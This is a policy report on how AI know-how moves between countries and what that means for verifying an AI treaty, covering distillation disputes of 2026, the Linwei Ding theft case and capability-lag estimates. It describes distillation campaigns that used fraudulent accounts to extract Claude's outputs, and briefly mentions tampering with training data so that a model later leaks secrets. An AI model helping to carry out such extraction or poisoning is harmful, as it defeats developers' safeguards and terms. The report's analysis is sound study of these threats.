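# The spread of AI know-how between states and what it means for treaty verification

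## What AI know-how is and why treaties have to deal with it

AI know-how is the knowledge people use to build artificial intelligence systems and run them well. It covers the design of a model, the method for training it, the techniques that make it cheaper to run, and the judgement of engineers. Companies and governments try to keep parts of it secret, but it still spreads across borders through papers, job changes, theft and the study of released products. This makes it harder for states that sign a treaty restricting AI to agree on what to restrict and to check each other's compliance.

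Analysts usually divide the inputs to a modern AI system into computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips running in large data centres. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods that turn chips and data into a working model. Compute is the easiest of the three to find and count, since a large data centre needs land, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and a satellite can photograph it. An algorithm may fit into a few sentences, and someone can copy it without removing the original. Many proposals for an AI treaty therefore start with compute.

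### Four things that people confuse

When officials worry about "AI secrets" crossing a border, they may have any of four things in mind.

Anyone can read published science. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and nobody can withdraw it now.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for instance its efficiency or performance. The definition covers both the idea and the working implementation. It excludes computing power, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for adjusting a network during training),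 unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey. An engineer who has managed several large training runs may see from a wobble in the error curve that a run is about to fail, and know what to change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat tacit knowledge as one of the places where an insight can be held. This report names it separately because a stolen document can transfer the rest of an insight abroad but usually does not transfer the tacit part.

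Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

The border between published science and insights shifts with time. Nearly all the examples that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give are methods that their inventors have since published, for the obvious reason that outsiders cannot cite a secret. They sort insights into three classes by the stage at which a developer applies them:

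- **Training.** A scaling law is a rule for predicting how much better a model gets as its compute and data grow. A developer who knows the rule can choose the right size of model for a budget before spending it.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their preferences to train it towards better ones. Methods of this class tend to be cheap, since they start from a model that already exists.
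- **Inference**, meaning the running of a finished model. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, so that it takes up less memory and answers faster. The RAND study also puts distillation in this class: training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

### Six properties of an insight

Algorithmic insights vary so much that a general estimate of how hard they are to protect would mean little. The RAND study gives six properties for judging an individual insight. The first four affect how easily it leaks, and the last two affect how much a rival would want it.

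| Property | Question | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does the insight contain? | One person can memorise it |
| Access | Who needs it in order to do their job? | Many engineers and contractors work with it |
| Medium | Where does it live? | It exists as code, documents and memory, each open to a different kind of theft |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Outputs, response times or test scores give it away |
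| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | A rival can use it almost anywhere |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable to its holder? | The advantage lasts for years |

AI know-how varies widely in how easily outsiders can observe it. Once reasoning models were on sale, competitors could easily notice the idea behind them, which is to work through a problem at length before answering. A subtle change to the training procedure, however, may leave no trace that a customer could find. Know-how varies just as widely in size. A prompt format takes a sentence to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

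An insight's shelf life lasts until a better technique replaces it or a rival discovers it independently. Either event ends the holder's advantage. Shelf life is therefore related to capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. The two can differ because a follower may catch up by another route without ever learning the leader's method.

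Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an AI insight is and how much information it contains, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to carry off. Participants in their workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism at the heart of the transformer, one of the field's most consequential ideas, could have leaked in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This evidence is the judgement of twenty specialists consulted in 2025, and nobody has a count of actual leaks to compare it with. But anyone can check that the transformer's central idea is short by reading the paper that introduced it.

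### A stolen model and a stolen method

A thief who copies a weight file has a usable model almost at once, and can run it or adapt it to a new task without doing any of the research that produced it. But the thief has only that one model, which becomes outdated as newer ones appear.

Someone who steals an insight learns a way of building models that they can apply to later models, but they get no finished model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a rival had obtained the core techniques before their inventors made them public, it would have had no new model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on markedly more useful. The RAND study therefore judges some insights to be, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

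The advantage depends on what the thief already has. A training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although he may be able to sell it to someone who has them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that good methods can greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs, but also that the developer may still need a lot of chips. Its V3 and R1 models, released in late 2024 and early 2025, competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The RAND study attributes this at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. But DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

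The two kinds of theft also overlap, because someone who has the weights can sometimes work out part of how the developer made them.

To put methods and chips on one scale, researchers use the idea of effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year while better algorithms have added about a threefold gain, which gives

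growth in effective compute per year ≈ 5 × 3 = 15.

For a follower, the same gain in efficiency reduces the training compute needed to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. Catch-up progress is how much this requirement falls each year.

### What a treaty would have to check

Parties to a treaty use verification to judge whether the others comply. An AI treaty might set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which it forbids a training run or requires a state to declare it. Verification would then probably have three layers. First, each state would declare its large data centres, the chips in them and its biggest training runs. Second, the other parties would check those declarations from a distance against satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales, or against readings from instruments that the host state has agreed to install.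 Third, where doubts remained, inspectors would visit to examine the machines and the operators' logs and question the staff. Distant monitoring can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it draws, but it is much less useful for determining whether the chips were used last month to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers.

Know-how weakens this scheme by changing what the limit achieves. If the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can stay within the threshold and still build a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If one state finds the improvement first, its permitted runs produce stronger models than its rival's. If the improvement then leaks, the rival's models get stronger too, with no additional chips for satellites or customs officers to detect. Post-training and inference methods cause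 a further difficulty, because a small team can apply them to an open-weight model while staying far below the threshold.

Whether this spread is bad depends on the method, and people disagree about it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether to diffuse or control general improvements "highly contested". They contrast techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Even parties that wanted the widest possible diffusion would have to adjust a compute threshold as methods improved, or accept that it permitted more capable models every year.

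The other difficulty is that inspections can themselves spread know-how. The records that would show whether a training run stayed within the rules (the code, the configuration files and the logs of what each group of chips was doing) also contain the developer's methods. Anything an inspector learns beyond whether the developer complied is collateral information. Hosts know how to stop an inspector from taking a weight file, which is large and has to leave on a drive or over a network, but they can't stop an inspector from remembering a short idea. The earlier qualification about a thief's resources is little reassurance here, because the parties with the most reason to inspect each other are also the most likely to have the chips and engineers to use what they see. A state that believes it is ahead therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it is complying, and other states would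 find its refusal hard to distinguish from an attempt to hide cheating.

Diplomats and engineers have several tools for limiting what an inspector learns. Managed access lets the host shield anything unrelated to compliance, within limits agreed beforehand. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. A cryptographic commitment is a short digital fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it, so that someone can check the file later. A zero-knowledge proof, also from cryptography, is a procedure that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It is harder to say how well any of these tools would work for AI training.

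### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits AI development, and the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have only begun to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and puts the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage limits AI development or provides for inspections.

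Early in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are also know-how, though presumably less sensitive than training methods, so even this modest plan requires each government to decide what it is willing to show the other.

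Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

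The United States and China kept competing over AI around the time of the meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and Bessent argued afterwards that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

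The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the November round for the 27th and were preparing it within the trade consultations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that the delegations met, or any public account of what the round produced.

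## How AI know-how crosses borders

Much AI know-how crosses borders legally. Routes differ widely in what they deliver and in what the receiver must already have to make any use of it.

### Published methods

A paper gives its readers an idea and, if it includes enough detail, a way to rebuild it. They still need engineers to turn the idea into working code and chips to test it on.

One method that DeepSeek published shows how little text a useful technique can take up. It is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and it is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Under GRPO the model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and the training procedure compares each answer with the others in its group:

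advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's scores)

If a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computing power the second network would need.

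Laboratories outside China adopted DeepSeek's GRPO method. The French company Mistral reported in 2025 that it had used a modified version to train Magistral, its first reasoning model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, cites GRPO as a sign of DeepSeek's good research taste. It also cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed.

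The exchange is uneven, though. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with many of the most notable inventions, including modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It thinks compute is part of the reason, since a laboratory needs a lot of chips to test whether an idea works at scale. Publication also helps followers catch up less than one might expect, because the leaders read the same papers. If a method halves everyone's computing costs, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute is still at the same relative disadvantage.

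### Open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can run it, see its architecture and calculate the probabilities behind every word it writes. Customers of a closed model usually can't do the last two. Downloading the model doesn't give people the training data or much of the training method unless the developer publishes those too.

Chinese companies develop many of the leading open models, and they have commercial reasons for giving them away. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, can still sell subscriptions and access to its own servers after others begin hosting its Kimi K3 model, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot doesn't have the hardware to serve every user itself, so wide adoption through other hosts also gives it influence it couldn't get alone.

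Developers change their minds about whether to release their models openly. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese search company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba had recently shown signs of moving toward closed models.

### People who change jobs

Hiring engineers is the best way to acquire their tacit knowledge, because they take it with them when they change employers. They usually remember many insights as well. The new employer needs enough money to attract them and enough chips to use their experience, since experience with very large training runs is less useful to a company that can't afford one.

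So far the United States seems to have gained more than it has lost from the movement of researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high when adjusted for the cost of living. Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers leave the richest laboratories for smaller ones, such as OpenAI for Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction.

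These figures cover people, and nobody seems to have measured how many methods moved with them. A high rate of staying is only mild reassurance for a company with a secret to keep, because if an insight is short enough to remember, one person who goes home with it may matter more than a hundred who stay.

### Knowing that it can be done

Once one AI laboratory has made a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and put their effort into reproducing it. Epoch AI names this effect after the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time within seven weeks. Rival laboratories learn only that an approach works and roughly where to look, and they have to supply the researchers, experiments and chips themselves.

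Epoch AI gives two examples of AI know-how spreading. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They guess that o1 took ten times as much, but call this guess speculative.

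Neither example isolates the effect of simply knowing that something can be done. OpenAI had disclosed some information about how o1 worked, and it later accused DeepSeek of extracting the model's hidden reasoning, so DeepSeek's R1 may also have benefited from distillation. Followers also can't skip the research. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from a rival's product.

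No security measure can close this route while companies sell what they build. A developer could block it only by keeping the capability entirely secret.

### Theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which somebody could obtain an algorithmic insight without authorisation, and they sort them into nine categories. The list runs from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. They took most of it from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights, because the same attacks work against both. Six entries are new, and five of those depend on someone seeing, hearing or remembering something: a former employee who knows the method, a skilled questioner who draws it out in conversation, surveillance from outside the building or inside it, and a glance over a shoulder at a screen. (The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later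 gives insights away.)

The RAND team then asked specialists which attacks were feasible for five levels of adversary. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The highest is a thousand experts with years to spend, up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. The specialists rated several routes as feasible at every level, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deception of staff, former employees, and tampering with third-party software used by the company. These routes work mainly because of the defender's human and organisational failures, so the attacker needs little technical skill. The workshop's participants were most worried about human intelligence, meaning the use of people to get secrets, and the study gives particular weight to staff who accidentally reveal something in conversation or in a conference talk.

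Only twenty specialists took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. They marked each attack as feasible or not, and the RAND team converted the totals to a five-point scale. With so few people, one changed answer moves a result by at least five percentage points, so the broad finding that simple human routes are open to almost anyone is much more reliable than any individual score.

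The best-documented theft followed a simple route. Evidence at his trial showed that Linwei Ding, then a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China*.

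Prosecutors said he was secretly working with two technology companies in Beijing at the time. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of one, and later founded and ran the other. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. He also applied to what prosecutors called a government-sponsored "talent plan" to attract people who would contribute to China's economic and technological growth. In his application, he wrote that he wanted to bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

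Most of the documents described Google's specialised AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. They contained much less about how to design or train a model. To benefit from them, a reader would need chip designers, a manufacturer able to make the chips and the money for a very large cluster. Since 2022, American export controls have also restricted what Chinese firms can buy.

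It is unclear whether China gained anything from the theft. To prove economic espionage under American law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that it did. The Los Angeles Times mentions no chip, cluster or model built from Google's documents. The case proves that an employee with ordinary access could take 2,000 pages over eleven months. It can't show how common such thefts are, because undetected thefts never reach a court.

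### What distillation passes on

Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, not access to the developer's offices or files. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student model learns to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities.

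Customers of a closed model see only the text. What people now call distillation is therefore better described as training on synthetic data, as the American researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The developer of the student sends the teacher many prompts, collects the answers, and adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

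where p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability that it gives to the second, and so on. As the loss falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers, but only for the kinds of task the prompts covered. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the student can also pick up a style of working through problems. The answers don't reveal the teacher's training data, the scoring rules its developer used, or the experiments that failed. Someone who distils a model therefore copies some of its behaviour but doesn't learn how to build the next one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that the student is unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards.

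How much capability distillation transfers depends on the subject and on the size of the student model. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In results that Epoch AI collected, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family scored 94.3% and 62.1% after distillation from R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing scores about 25%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill.

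To train its own model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), the receiver needs a huge number of useful prompts as well as a subscription. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes writing these prompts as often the hardest part. The receiver also needs chips and a training process that the answers fit. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers made the student worse, and the strongest model is frequently not the best teacher.

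### The accusations of 2026

Distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 23 February Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid such use.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it sought |
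|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers for reinforcement learning; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in longer tasks; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding in longer tasks; use and coordination of tools |

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from technical records, and in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It has also long supported export controls on chips and used the post to argue for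 them.

Other American developers made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to harvest outputs from OpenAI's models. Google Cloud also reported attempts to extract the capabilities of its Gemini models, but said these came from researchers and private companies around the world.

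On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, a leading Anthropic model, to build it.

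In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offered this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction.

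China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day as baseless. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique, accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' business, and threatens countermeasures if the United States suppresses Chinese firms on this pretext. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's position is a little awkward because, when it answered the earlier charge about Kimi K3, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it widely, as the translators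 at Georgetown University observe in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American developers distil Chinese models. The accusation has some basis. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, and Thinking Machines could legally learn from it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of their models. Developers in both countries use the same technique, and the disagreement is over whether a company may sell a model's answers to the public and still forbid competitors to learn from them.

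### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. The agencies' claim is much stronger, because it implies that these companies' progress would largely stop without distillation.

Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit. According to SecureWorld, it ties the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to a list of teacher models that includes Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those five came out. The agencies may mean later versions with the same names, and the list also includes some variants of GPT-4 that are old enough. But most of the listed models came out too late to have helped train the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous. Lambert similarly thinks that Fable 5 came out too late to have had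 any real effect on Kimi K3.

The quantities suggest a useful ingredient. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in his Interconnects article, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax together

16.4 million exchanges × 10,000 to 25,000 tokens ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens.

Lambert rounds this to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. He and his colleagues used about 20 billion to fine-tune Olmo 3, a fully open American model. He thinks that Claude's answers could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models after their initial training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, probably the work of a small team trying something out. That judgment depends on how long the exchanges were. If they were as long as he assumes, they would total between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But much of what DeepSeek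 requested was grading, which may have produced shorter answers. Anthropic could only count the traffic that it detected on its own models, so the true totals are probably higher.

The way developers now train their best models gives a stronger reason for doubt. They use a teacher's answers mostly at an early stage, to give the student a first grasp of how to reason or handle a new type of task, and then run long rounds of reinforcement learning. A developer can't get this second part from a rival, because the scores in the GRPO formula have to belong to the student's own attempts, and training works by making the better attempts more likely. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more of a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post,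 takes much the same view, describing synthetic data from leading models as an efficient way to start but not the main driver of Chinese progress.

Anthropic, however, maintains that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, and Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving in compute supports this. Chinese researchers also describe distillation openly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes distilled models that Chinese organisations use, or propose to use, for surveillance, military operations and cyber operations.

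The government's statements are not fully consistent. In its April memo, it conceded that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1, a Z.AI model. If he is right, Z.AI probably added something of its own, although a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher through careful data selection and fast iteration.

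On the public evidence, distillation is better described as a supplement than as "core", though it is a valuable one for some companies. The agencies may have unpublished intelligence. The most direct test would be to cut off access and see how much the companies' progress slowed. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories most. Large technology groups such as Xiaomi and ByteDance would be less affected because they have plenty of data from their own products.

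## How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure a capability lag in months, by picking a test and comparing when the leader's and the follower's models first reached a given score. Published estimates of the lag for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, range from two to eight months, so an estimate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

### Looking back and looking ahead

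OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which reached similar scores on several benchmarks, on 20 January 2025. That put DeepSeek roughly four months (130 days) behind OpenAI.

DeepSeek took much longer than another four months to reach OpenAI's position in January 2025. OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the version of o3 released in April 2025 scores 147.3. R1 scored 142.2 even after an update in May 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 146.5, which is level with o3 within the margin of error. DeepSeek therefore matched o3 more than eleven months after OpenAI announced it, and seven and a half months after customers could use it.

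Nearly all published figures measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one, which can be calculated immediately. A government that wants to know how long its present advantage will last needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to match today's leader, because the actual time is known only once the follower gets there.

Even in hindsight, the measured lag depends on which model's release analysts count from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if analysts count from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which still outscored it, and more than eight months behind if they count from the release of GPT-5, which it had overtaken.

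### The figures for 2026

Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treated it as having caught up.

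This rule counts uncertain cases in the follower's favor. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI puts China's average lag behind the United States since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. American companies built every leading model in that time. The Chinese lag is longer than the open-model lag partly because the open group includes American models, such as Meta's Llama series, which were probably ahead of China's for a while. By 2026 most of the leading open models were Chinese, so the two comparisons now overlap heavily.

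DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, shows how much estimates can differ for one model. DeepSeek's technical paper says that V4 trails the leaders by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the model on cyber tasks, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its cyber skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

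| Basis of the estimate | Where it places V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI reads them | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | Level with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network, AISI | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
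| Full set of tests, CAISI | Level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA, a public science test (90% against 91%), and beat it on a set of competition mathematics problems (97% against 92%). It scored lower than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private (44% against 60%), and on ARC-AGI-2, a partly private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%).

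Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or because its questions have leaked into their training data. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models do this more, and warns that its estimate of a four-month gap may therefore be too low. CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Z.ai, its developer, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. CAISI had fixed its list of tests for DeepSeek V4 before it saw the results, so it didn't choose tests because the model had done badly on them.

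CAISI turns its scores into a single scale with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results when

probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the published scale for these abilities, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

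The lag also depends on the skill being tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but level on cyber tasks with Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The six-month overall lag is shorter than V4 Pro's eight months, but it doesn't prove that China's lag shrank between April and June, because the benchmarks CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro did badly.

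AISI's results put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on the length of the task. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the model matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack in a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

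The lag on cyber tasks was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four months for GLM-5.2. AISI warns against assuming the lag will keep shrinking, because two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever measured. Such jumps don't affect the lag at first, because it is measured from the release of the model that an open model has matched. GLM-5.2 has matched a model from February, but the April models are much further ahead of it in ability than a four-month lag suggests.

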